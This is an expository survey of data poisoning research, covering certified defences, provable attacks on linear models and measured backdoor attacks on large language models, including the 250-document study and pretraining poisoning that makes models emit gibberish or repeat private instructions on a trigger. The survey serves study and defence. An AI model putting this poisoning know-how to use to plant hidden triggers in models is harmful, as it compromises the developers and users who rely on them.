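The formula uses only the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different part. Each insertion or deletion therefore affects one model and at most one vote. If 70 of 100 models vote "legitimate" and 30 vote "spam", the attacker must flip 20 votes to produce a tie. The certificate is thus about half the winner's lead and never exceeds k/2. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

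The proof assumes nothing about the data distribution or the attacker's computing power, and the defender doesn't need a clean training set. If an attacker has already made fewer changes than the certificate allows, the prediction is the same as it would have been on the clean data. That prediction may still be wrong, because the certificate only rules out errors caused by the attacker.

The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

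| Data set | Models (k) | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

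With more models, the attacker has to flip more votes, but each model has less data to learn from. Going from 1,200 to 3,000 models raises the certificate slightly on the digits, but on the photographs and traffic signs, the models become so inaccurate that using more of them lowers the certificate.

If the attacker can change only labels, each model can safely learn from all the images, using only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version certifies half of the CIFAR-10 images against 392 label flips, and its accuracy is 89%. It offers no guarantee against the theorem's attacker, who replaces whole examples.

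*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the basic scheme by using each example to train several models, in a pattern that gives stronger certificates.

### Why 20 changes can fail when 400 are enough

Deep Partition Aggregation is a deterministic learner, so the attack theorem applies to it. To compare the theorem with the learner's guarantee against small numbers of changes, we can use a variant by Hanneke and colleagues that splits the training set into consecutive blocks and trains one model on each, so replacing one email affects only one model.

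Suppose each model is wrong about the target message with probability q, where q is below 1/2. The models err independently because they learn from separate, independent emails. On average, the attacker has to flip

k(1/2 − q)

votes to reach a tie, so about that many changes are certified. With k = 100 and q = 0.3, this is 20.

Without an attack, the vote goes wrong only if at least half of the models err. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this:

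ε ≤ exp(−2k(1/2 − q)²)

In the example, ε is at most 0.03%. The average budget of the idealised MUCIO attack is √(2m · ln(1/ε)). Substituting the bound on ε shows that this budget is at least

2(1/2 − q) · √(mk)

With m = 10,000, this is 400. Fewer than 20 changes typically fail, and a budget of at least 400 is enough on average. The number of changes needed is between these two figures and depends on how many emails it takes to flip one model's vote. The two results can't conflict, because the attack's budget is at least 2√(m/k) times the certificate, and k can't exceed m.

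The calculation also shows how a defender can avoid the √m rule. If the archive grows to a million emails and the defender keeps 100 emails in each part, there are 10,000 models. The certificate rises to 2,000 changes and the attack's budget to at least 40,000, which are still 0.2% and 4% of the data. The attacker's share of the data doesn't shrink as it does for other learners, because adding models makes ε fall exponentially. But this works only for messages that a model trained on 100 emails usually gets right. If q is above 1/2, the vote will usually be wrong without any attack.

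### The most poison any learner can withstand

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately on some input, then no learner with m examples can withstand more than a constant multiple of m/n poisoned ones.

They proved this in several special cases, including one where the labels of different inputs are unrelated and the learner can only memorise them. Suppose there are 100 possible messages, each equally likely. A learner needs around 100 examples to have a good chance of seeing the target message. In a training set of 10,000, the target appears about 100 times. An attacker who flips the labels on half of those copies, about 50, leaves the learner with no evidence either way. That number of changes is of the same order as m/n = 10,000/100 = 100.

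If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is optimal up to a constant factor, provided it uses the most data-efficient learner. The defender makes each part just large enough to learn from, which gives about m/n models and a certificate of the same order. Better methods for learning from small data sets therefore also improve the defence. Wang and colleagues doubled the certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without losing accuracy, by changing the data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

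Hanneke and colleagues proved a related limit for an attacker who knows the test input and may replace a fraction η of the training set. If some candidate rule fits the data perfectly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the candidate rules are by the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible combination. A deterministic learner achieves this error by partitioning and voting.

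Suppose η is 0.1% and m is 10,000, so the attacker can replace 10 emails. The learner trains 70 models on about 143 emails each. The attacker can flip at most 10 of the 70 votes, so an attack can succeed only on messages that at least 25 models already get wrong. A good learner's error after 143 examples is on the order of d/143, so on average that share of the models is wrong about a random message. By Markov's inequality, the share of messages that at least 25 models get wrong is at most about 2.8 × d/143, which is about 2% for d = 1.

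Deterministic learners do much worse when no rule fits the data perfectly. Suppose half the copies of one message are spam and half are legitimate, so even the best rule errs half the time. If a filter uses the more common label among 10,000 training copies, an attacker can make it give either label. An attacker who knows the label of the next copy needs about 116 changes to make the filter wrong 99% of the time.

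Every deterministic learner has this weakness at some proportion of spam. A learner that learns at all answers "spam" when nearly all copies are spam and "legitimate" when nearly none are, so at some proportion in between it is equally likely to give either answer. The attacker can then use the √m theorem to produce whichever answer is wrong. Hanneke and colleagues concluded that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least twice as many errors as the best rule, and left open whether randomness would help.

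Chornomaz and colleagues showed that it does. A randomised learner can keep its error within about √(dη) of the best rule's, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do much better. For example, when η = 1%, the error of the filter that samples 101 emails rises by 8 percentage points, from 50% to 58%, while √η is 10%. For more complicated sets of rules, their learner uses a technique from privacy research: it picks a rule at random, strongly favouring those with few errors on the training set.

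The general guarantee is still too weak to be useful in practice. It limits the excess error to at most 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), where e is 2.718…, and this is below 100% only if dη is less than about four in a million. An attacker who changes one email in 10,000 already exceeds that.

### Certificates for a single trained model

Abstract Gradient Training can certify a model without splitting the data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it. Alongside each weight, the method keeps an interval that contains every value an attacker could have given that weight.

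Each interval starts as a single point. At each training step, the method computes the largest and smallest possible update to each weight, given the current intervals and the permitted changes to the data, and widens the intervals accordingly. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must also cap each example's influence. A prediction is certified if it stays the same for all weights within the final intervals.

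The interval method usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but its intervals can become very wide because it assumes the worst case for every weight at once, even though no single attack could cause them all. In a test with a 10-parameter model, 128 training points and one label flip, the interval method took about two seconds and an exact solver took 54 minutes. The method's intervals were 22 times as wide in total as the exact ones.

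The method works best on small models, large batches and short training runs. One test used a network with two small convolutional layers to recognise eye disease in retinal scans. The certificates covered only the fine-tuning of its last layer on a disease absent from its earlier training data. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the accuracy before fine-tuning until the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 3,000 new-disease scans in each batch. This budget applies to each batch separately, so it isn't directly comparable with budgets for a whole training set.

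On handwritten digits, Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger certificates than Abstract Gradient Training in every setting the two papers tested. But it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

### The cost of an ensemble for a language model

Training an ensemble need not take more computation than training one model, since each example is used by only one model. Classification does take more, because every model has to process every input. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reduced this extra computation by making the models narrower as their number grew. On 1.28 million small photographs, 16 narrow models took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide model. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds with the narrow models and 14 seconds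 with the wide one.

Suppose a language model developer has a billion documents and wants to certify an answer against 100 insertions or deletions. If each model gets the answer wrong 30% of the time, this takes 500 models, each trained on two million documents. Suppose also that training a single model on everything would take 10²⁵ operations. If each of the 500 models is as large as that one, training them all also takes 10²⁵ operations, but every answer takes 500 times as much computation. If each is 500 times smaller, an answer takes about as much computation as it would from the single model, but each model gets only 4 × 10¹⁹ operations of training. These models would be much less capable, and voting can't make up for knowledge that most of them lack. Their error rate on hard questions would probably exceed 50%, which would make the certificate worthless.

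Withstanding √m changes is even less practical. For a billion documents, √m is about 32,000, and withstanding that many changes would take about 158,000 models, each trained on about 6,300 documents. That is far too little text to train a useful language model from scratch.

Ensembles are more practical in post-training, when developers adapt an existing model with a much smaller data set. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token, the short piece of text a language model produces at each step. Changing one token changes the context for every later token, so a certificate for a whole answer has to account for this.

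They also introduced certificates against specific harmful outputs, which can be much stronger than certificates against any change in the output. Suppose 60 of 100 models vote for the token "transfer", 30 for "pay" and 10 for "delete". An attacker needs about 15 changes to make "pay" win but 26 to make "delete" win. If only "delete" would do harm, the larger number applies.

With this method, Ghitu and Wicker certified an AI agent's calls to outside software against attackers who modify up to 0.5% of the data. In training on human preferences, they could certify runs of eight tokens against any change. The ensembles also cut the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Generating text remained slow, and updating only part of each model sped up generation but weakened the guarantees. The certificates cover only the data divided among the models, so if the models all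 start from the same pre-trained model, poison in its training data can affect every vote.

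## Attacks with guarantees against linear and convex models

The polynomial-time attack on arbitrary learners needs so many training runs because it uses only the learner's outputs. An attacker who knows that the victim fits a linear model can replace most, and sometimes all, of those runs with a calculation.

Linear models usually have a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl as a function of the model's weights, so any weights at which it is flat in every direction are a best fit. The gradient lists the loss's slope along each weight, and the gradient for the whole training set is the sum of the gradients for the individual examples. To make the victim learn particular weights, the attacker adds examples whose gradients at those weights cancel those of the honest data.

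### When one example is enough

Suppose a company predicts how many minutes an email takes to answer by multiplying the email's number of attachments by a weight w. Linear regression picks the w with the smallest sum of squared errors. All 10,000 emails in the training set have one attachment and took five minutes to answer, so w is 5.

An attacker wants the weight w to be 6. At that value, the model's prediction for each honest email is one minute too high, so each email pulls w down with a force of 1 (the error times the number of attachments), and together they pull with a force of 10,000. The attacker adds one email that has 100 attachments and took 700 minutes. The model predicts 600 minutes, so this email pulls w up with a force of 100 × 100 = 10,000. The forces cancel, and the company's next training run returns a weight of 6.

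In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) proves that in linear regression one such example is enough to reach any target model, whatever the honest data and the number of weights. The attacker must know the honest data and be free to choose extreme values. If the company discards emails that took more than an hour, no single email can pull with a force above 150, and the attacker needs 67 emails.

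### Steering a classifier towards a chosen model

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, give an attack that works for classifiers as well. The attacker first picks a target model that behaves as desired, then repeats three steps:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison examples chosen so far.
2. Among all possible examples, find the one on which this model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most.
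3. Add that example to the poison.

The attacker stops when the largest difference in loss between the trained model and the target falls below a chosen limit. The trained model is then not much worse than the target on any possible input.

The convergence proof treats training as a game. In each round, a player picks a model, sees a new example and incurs the model's loss on it. The player's regret is their total loss minus the total loss the best single model would have incurred. Step 1 matches the strategy of always picking the model with the lowest total loss so far. If the loss is convex and training includes a suitable penalty on large weights, the regret of a player using this strategy grows only in proportion to log T after T rounds.

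The attacker chooses each example to make the current model pay as much more than the target as possible. If that difference stayed large for many rounds, the player's regret would exceed its limit, so at some point the difference must become small. After T poison examples, the attack has reached a model whose largest difference from the target is at most

(regret + extra loss) / (γT)

The extra loss is the target's total loss on the clean data minus that of the model trained on clean data alone, and γ is a constant that depends on the target and the task. If the extra loss is 500 and γ is 1, then, ignoring the regret, 1,000 poison examples reduce the difference to 0.5 and 10,000 reduce it to 0.05. An attacker therefore needs fewer poison examples to reach a target that fits the clean data fairly well.

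Suya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of poison examples needed to produce the target model. Suppose another model's total loss on the clean data is 500 lower than the target's, and each poison example can reduce that gap by at most 2. With fewer than 250 poison examples, the other model still has the lower total loss, so training won't return the target. The full formula also accounts for the penalty on large weights. The attacker can use any model trained during the attack for this comparison, so the bound takes little extra computation.

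### How close the attack comes to the minimum

Suya and colleagues tested the attack on support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier. On census data, they picked groups of low earners, all of whom the clean model classified correctly, and tried to get each whole group classified as high earners. On images of the digits 1 and 7 (MNIST 1–7) and of dogs and fish (Dogfish), they tried to lower overall accuracy. The lower bound in the table is for the model that the attack actually produced.

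| Task | Clean examples | Poison examples | Lower bound | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, first group | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Census, second group | 15,682 | 2,097 | 1,831 | 100% | 0.0% |
| MNIST 1–7, aiming for 5% error | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 | 98.9% | 94.6% |
| MNIST 1–7, aiming for 15% error | 13,007 | 6,192 | 4,904 | 98.9% | 85.9% |
| Dogfish, aiming for 30% error | 1,800 | 169 | 83 | 98.5% | 71.7% |

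On the census data, the attack used at most 16% more examples than the minimum needed to produce the models it reached. On the images, it sometimes used about twice the lower bound, so a more efficient attack may exist.

The first census attack took 1,866 training runs, one per poison example. For a training set of the same size, the simple formula for the polynomial-time attack gives about 6 × 10¹⁰ runs. The attacker can save more time by adding several copies of each example at once. On MNIST 1–7, adding two copies at a time roughly halved the running time and lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.7%.

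The attack still needed a lot of poison, equal to 12% of the clean examples for the first census group and almost half of them for the hardest MNIST target. The KKT attack, an older method that also aims at a particular model, did about as well on the images with support vector machines but much worse with logistic regression. With the same number of poison examples, the new attack reduced accuracy on one census group to 0.5%, while the KKT attack reduced it only to 95.8%.

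Attacks based on concentration of measure can't target a specific model in this way. Suya and colleagues explain that these attacks raise the probability of outcomes that already have a non-negligible chance of occurring, and that untampered data usually has a negligible chance of producing one particular model. That model would almost never appear in the polynomial-time attack's training runs, so the attack couldn't measure which changes help.

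Suya and colleagues' theorem assumes that the attacker knows the clean data and the training procedure, and can add examples with any features and any labels. A clean-label attacker couldn't use most of these examples. The theorem also requires a convex loss and an exact search in step 2. The search was only approximate for logistic regression, so experiments support those results but the full guarantee doesn't apply.

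### How much poison a particular model requires

*Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), shows how to calculate, without any training, how much poison is needed to produce a target model. For least-squares regression, any amount is enough because a single example can have an arbitrarily strong influence, but for logistic regression the amount must reach a threshold.

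Let w be the target's weights and g the average gradient of the clean data at those weights. Multiply each weight by the matching entry of g and add up the results to get w·g. If this is positive, the clean data pull the model back from w, and the poison has to push the other way. But each poison example can contribute only so much. If the target gives an example a score of t, counted as positive when it agrees with the label, the example contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ) to the sum. This is never lower than about −0.278, which it reaches at t = 1.28. The number of poison examples per clean example must therefore be at least

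(w·g) / 0.278

or about 3.6 times w·g. If the attacker may choose any features, this amount is also enough.

The threshold depends on the target model's weights, and models with different weights can make the same decisions. Suppose a target filter misclassifies all 10,000 clean emails, with a score of 1 on the wrong side for each. Then w·g is 0.73 and the threshold is 2.6, so the attacker needs more than 26,000 poison emails. Dividing every weight by 100 changes none of the filter's decisions but lowers the threshold to 0.018, or about 180 emails. These emails need much larger feature values to get a similar score from the smaller weights, so an attacker who can't use extreme values can't reduce the number of emails this way.

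Hoang also states the one-example result for logistic regression, but the threshold contradicts it. One poison example among 10,000 clean ones is a ratio of 0.0001, far too low to produce the first of these filters. The formula in Hoang's proof gives an example whose gradient has the right direction but generally the wrong size.

### Tests from logistic regression to residual networks

Lu and colleagues find the poison examples with an attack called Gradient Canceling. The attacker fixes the number of poison examples and adjusts their features until the total gradient at the target model's weights is close to zero, which requires no training runs. The target models come from a separate method that directly alters a trained model's weights to reduce its accuracy, as if the attacker could overwrite them. Lu and colleagues then compare the accuracy lost by overwriting the weights with the accuracy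 lost by training on the poisoned data.

The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. Amounts of poison are percentages of the clean data, so a threshold of 115% means 115 poison images for every 100 clean ones. ResNets are residual networks, a common type of deep image classifier.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Loss from overwriting | Loss with 3% poison | Loss with 10% poison | Threshold | Loss at threshold |
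|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.4% | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 115% | 69.7 |
| Three-layer network, digits | 98.0% | 20.0 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 248% | 19.1 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.1% | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 98% | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 129% | 20.0 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 108% | 22.8 |

At the threshold, poisoning does nearly as much damage as overwriting the weights. With 3% poison, the best earlier attack in the comparison lowered accuracy by only 2 to 6 points, depending on the model.

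Lu and colleagues describe the threshold as the point at which poisoning becomes effective, but their results don't quite support that. With only 10% poison, logistic regression had already lost 64 of the 71 points. An attacker who wants a bad model, rather than one exact set of weights, can do a lot of harm well below the threshold.

Much of the damage also relied on unusual inputs. Limiting the poison to the range of values in the clean images reduced the loss for logistic regression at 10% poison from 63.8 points to 26.8.

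For neural networks, the theory gives only a minimum amount of poison. Less than this can't produce the target weights, but more may not produce them either, because the loss isn't convex and training can reach other weights. The thresholds in the table come from the two-class formula, which matched the experiments better than the limit Lu and colleagues prove for several classes. That limit is about four times lower for the ten-class data sets and eleven times lower for TinyImageNet.

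### Bounding the damage from every attack

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates how much damage any attack could do, whatever model it aims at, when the defender removes outliers and then trains a model with a convex loss. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and can add examples but not change existing ones.

The bound holds because training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the total after an attack can't exceed the total for any fixed model on the same data. A fixed model's total is at most its loss on the clean data, plus the number of poison examples times its largest loss on any example that would pass the outlier filter. The defender can calculate this limit for many models and keep the smallest result.

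An online-learning procedure, which later inspired Suya and colleagues' attack, searches for a good model to use in the bound. At each step it finds the permitted example with the largest loss and adjusts the model to reduce that loss. Together, these examples form an actual attack. The gap between the damage from this attack and the bound is at most the average regret, which shrinks as the number of poison examples grows.

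Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an idealised filter that knows the true centre of each class and removes examples too far from it. On MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, none of their attacks raised the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, while the certified limits were 7% and 10% respectively. A set of 25,000 film reviews was much easier to attack, and 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker has many ways to build harmful examples that don't look like outliers.

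A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. The attacker can then shift the estimated centres so that the filter lets through examples it should have removed. With 30% poison, the error on MNIST 1–7 rose from 1% to 40%, and on Dogfish from 1% to 22%. With 5% or less, both data sets remained safe.

The certificates are approximate because they assume that the model does about as well on new data as on the training data, and that removing outliers from the clean data hardly changes the model. Computing them requires a clean data set, so they are more useful for comparing defences in advance than for protecting a system already in use. The bounds fail for non-convex losses, because an attacker might lead training into a poor local minimum.

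### Robust averaging with many parameters

Another defence keeps every example in the training set but limits the influence of each one. Ordinary training averages the examples' gradients at each step, so one very large gradient can dominate the average. A robust learner can shorten any gradient above a fixed length before averaging, which gives the clipped mean, or replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

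Hoang proves that these defences can fail for linear and logistic regression once the number of parameters D reaches

169 H² / P²

where H is the number of honest examples and P the number of poisoned ones. If there is one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, that is 1.69 million parameters. With high probability, the attacker can then turn any chosen model into a stationary point, where the robust gradient is zero and training stops.

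This is because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For the geometric median, only the direction of each honest gradient matters. If all H gradients pointed the same way, their combined pull would be H, but they point in so many directions that it averages at most 12H/√D, which is less than 1% of H with 1.69 million parameters. The attacker can hold the median at zero with P examples whose gradients are zero at the target, provided P is at least 13H/√D. Squaring this condition gives the formula above.

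For linear regression, such examples are easy to make. The attacker draws features from the same distribution as the honest data and labels each example with the target model's prediction. A filter that uses only the features cannot distinguish the poisoned examples from the honest ones.

The theorem's other conditions make the figure of 1.69 million less alarming. The honest features must be equally spread in every direction, which isn't true of words in emails or pixels in photographs. The number of honest examples must also be at least 6,272 · D · ln D. For 1.69 million parameters, that is about 150 billion honest examples, along with 1.5 billion poisoned ones. Hoang gives a variant for smaller data sets, but it requires P to be at least 728 · √(H · ln D). With 1.69 million parameters and fewer than about 7.6 million honest examples, the poisoned examples would have to outnumber the honest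 ones.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach the target. In logistic regression, an example has a zero gradient only if all its features are zero. Such examples have a zero gradient for every model, so under the geometric median they would halt training almost anywhere it started instead of moving the model to the target. With the clipped mean, the limit of 0.278 per example still applies, so the theorem can't hold for logistic regression when the target's weights are large enough.

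Hoang's experiments suggest that poisoning can do harm with far less data than the theorem requires. Two poisoned inputs among 5,002 seriously damaged a linear regression that used a different robust average, which discards the most extreme values for each weight. In most tests, adding parameters helped at first and then hurt, and the best number of parameters fell as the amount of poison rose. But the attacker in these experiments injected gradients directly instead of training examples. For any gradient in linear regression, there is a training example that produces it, but in classification there may not be.

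The theorem covers only the geometric median and the clipped mean. It doesn't affect certificates from Deep Partition Aggregation, which hold for any number of parameters. Hoang argues informally that similar problems could arise in neural networks, and that models in highly adversarial settings should not exceed billions of parameters. He leaves a proof for neural networks open.

### One example without knowledge of the data

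Hoang's single-example attack on undefended linear regression requires the attacker to know all the honest data. In *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that an attacker who knows much less can still plant a backdoor with one example. Their theorem covers linear regression with squared error and linear classification with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. In both cases, it assumes that the victim trains with a penalty on large weights and finds the exact optimum.

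The attacker picks one direction in the space of features, such as the count of a rare word. They need to know the size of the training set and the mean and variance of the honest data's total magnitude in that direction. For regression, the labels and the model's outputs must also stay within known limits, −K to K. The attacker then adds one example that lies entirely in that direction, with the label 1 and a length η greater than

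(s + √(s² + 4φ(1 − φ)/C)) / (2φ)

Here s is 2K times an upper estimate of the honest data's total magnitude, C is the weight that training gives to the errors relative to the penalty, and 1 − φ is the lowest prediction the attacker will accept for the poison example. (The published estimate uses the variance where Chebyshev's inequality gives the standard deviation, so it is too low when the variance is below 1.)

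If no honest email contains the word, s is zero. With C = 1 and φ = 0.5, any length above 1 then makes the attack certain to work. The poisoned model also gives exactly the same predictions on clean emails as one trained without the poison, since the two parts of the training problem don't interact. But suppose 10,000 honest emails have an average magnitude of 0.1 in the chosen direction. Their total is 1,000, so with K = 1 the guarantee requires a length of about 4,000 even before allowing for chance variation, which is large enough for a defender to spot easily.

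To use the backdoor, the attacker adds more of the same pattern to an input. For regression, the amount needed to get a prediction of exactly 1 depends on the trained model's outputs, so the attacker has to know or query them.

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on four data sets, using the direction in which the data varied least. A length of 1 or 10 was enough in practice. On phishing websites, the poisoned classifier gave the attacker's label to every test input with the trigger, while its accuracy on normal inputs fell only from 92.5% to 92.4%. On spam emails, the backdoor also worked every time, and accuracy on normal inputs fell from 82.9% to 81.8%.

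An attacker who can add unlimited amounts of a feature can often fool even a clean linear model, because a large enough amount will decide the outcome if the feature has any non-zero weight. On the spam emails, the clean classifier already gave the attacker's label to 18% of the inputs with the trigger, averaged over five runs. The spread of the results is consistent with one run at about 92% and four at zero. Poisoning makes the backdoor reliable and lets the attacker use a direction in which normal inputs have very small components.

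The theorem is a special case of Peinemann and colleagues' one-poison hypothesis, that an attacker can backdoor any machine-learning model with a single example and little knowledge of the data. They leave more complex models to future work. For language models, the evidence that a small, roughly constant number of documents is enough comes from experiments.

### Turning malicious gradients into training data

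In federated learning, many users train a shared model without handing over their data. Each user computes a gradient and sends it to a central server. A dishonest user could send any gradient, which seems to give them much more power than someone who can only supply bad training examples.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that for convex losses an attacker who supplies data can reach the same targets as one who sends gradients. Their theorem concerns systems in which each user has a personal model tied to a shared one. If a user can steer the shared model to a target by sending gradients that converge, then some data set from that user will bring the shared model as close to the target as desired. The converse is also true. The theorem requires that the system learn a user's preferred model whenever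 that user supplies enough consistent data, a condition that linear and logistic regression meet.

The proof first finds a personal model that would lead an honest user to send nearly the same final gradient. The attacker then submits enough data labelled by that model for the system to learn it. The theorem gives no upper bound on how much data this takes. For linear regression with a penalty on the squared distance between the models, one example is enough, but its features grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number. The attacker can avoid these extreme values by splitting the example into many ordinary-sized ones, but their number also grows with the square of the number of users.

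Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this attack on images of digits, with ten honest users who had 6,000 each. The attacker added 2,000 examples, equal to 3.3% of the honest data, and made the shared model label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. These examples contained pixel values that no real image could have. A version with valid values also worked but needed much more data. In a separate test with malicious gradients, the attack failed when the researchers tied the models together by plain distance instead of squared distance, which limits each user's influence on the shared model.

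The equivalence doesn't extend to whole neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes a network's weights but not its behaviour, so a user's data can't determine a unique set of weights. The theory applies to the last layer if the rest of the network stays fixed, but the attacker then has to find inputs that produce the required features.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, by Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), tests experimentally how far malicious gradients carry over to whole networks. Their attacker sees the model's current weights and creates new poison at every training step, which someone posting a fixed set of examples online can't do. At each step, the attacker searches for valid images whose gradients resemble a malicious one. With 1% poison in each batch, the attack made training collapse in three of four runs on a small convolutional network trained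 with stochastic gradient descent.

The attack failed against Adam, a more common method that rescales each update. The network's best accuracy fell only from 67% to 66% with 1% poison, and to 62% with 20%. Sending malicious gradients directly reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, with only 1% of the inputs. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the limited range of gradients that valid images can produce. Each image in the test has 3,072 values to adjust, far fewer than the weights in a typical network.

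## Attacks measured on large language models

Researchers have measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model, but nobody has proved the one-poison hypothesis for these models. Developers train them in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, developers use far fewer, more carefully chosen examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An outsider who can only publish web pages may be able to poison the pretraining data, but usually not the post-training data.

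In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned the pre-training data and then checked whether the effects persisted after post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. One made the model write gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase, another made it repeat its private instructions, and a third biased its comparisons of products and facts. The gibberish attack persisted even when 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poison.

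Like most researchers at the time, Zhang and colleagues stated the attacker's budget as a share of the training data. On that view, large models are relatively safe because developers train them on more text. An attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of the data has to supply a billion tokens for every trillion the developer collects.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly matters for a simple backdoor (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also got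 half and double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination with three random seeds.

The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect it, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the phrase, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a value of 50 means that each token is about as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50.

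The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack succeeded on the largest model even though that model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

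Three budgets are too few to show that every model needs exactly the same number of poisoned documents, since one might need 120 and another 240. The training curves that Anthropic published with its summary of the study give some of the missing detail. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter models after roughly 150 to 250, so the larger models needed, if anything, fewer.

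Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depended little on the size of the data set in fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. For GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work over 80% of the time, whether the whole data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the formula that best fit these results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the data set's size, so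 a hundred times more data requires only a handful more poisoned examples. The researchers warn, however, that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the victim trains the model. When Souly and colleagues varied GPT-3.5's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, that number ranged from 20 to 90.

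### What the study left open

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training, but their tests on the language switch suggest that such backdoors can be fragile. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Training on German questions with English answers nearly eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and about 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%. This was an easy case for the defender because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, which a real defender wouldn't know.

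They also tested only simple behaviours. Anthropic adds in its summary that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters, or for more harmful goals such as planting flaws in code, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve than making a model produce gibberish.

### Why these attacks need no search

The polynomial-time attack assumes nothing about the learner, so the attacker has to train models to find out what each example does. Someone who poisons a language model already knows that it learns to continue text the way its training documents do. If the attacker wants the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, they can write documents in which gibberish follows that phrase, and the model learns the behaviour when the victim trains it on them.

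The attacker in the 250-document study therefore needs no training runs. Even gradient matching, which takes comparatively little compute, requires a trained model for designing the poison.

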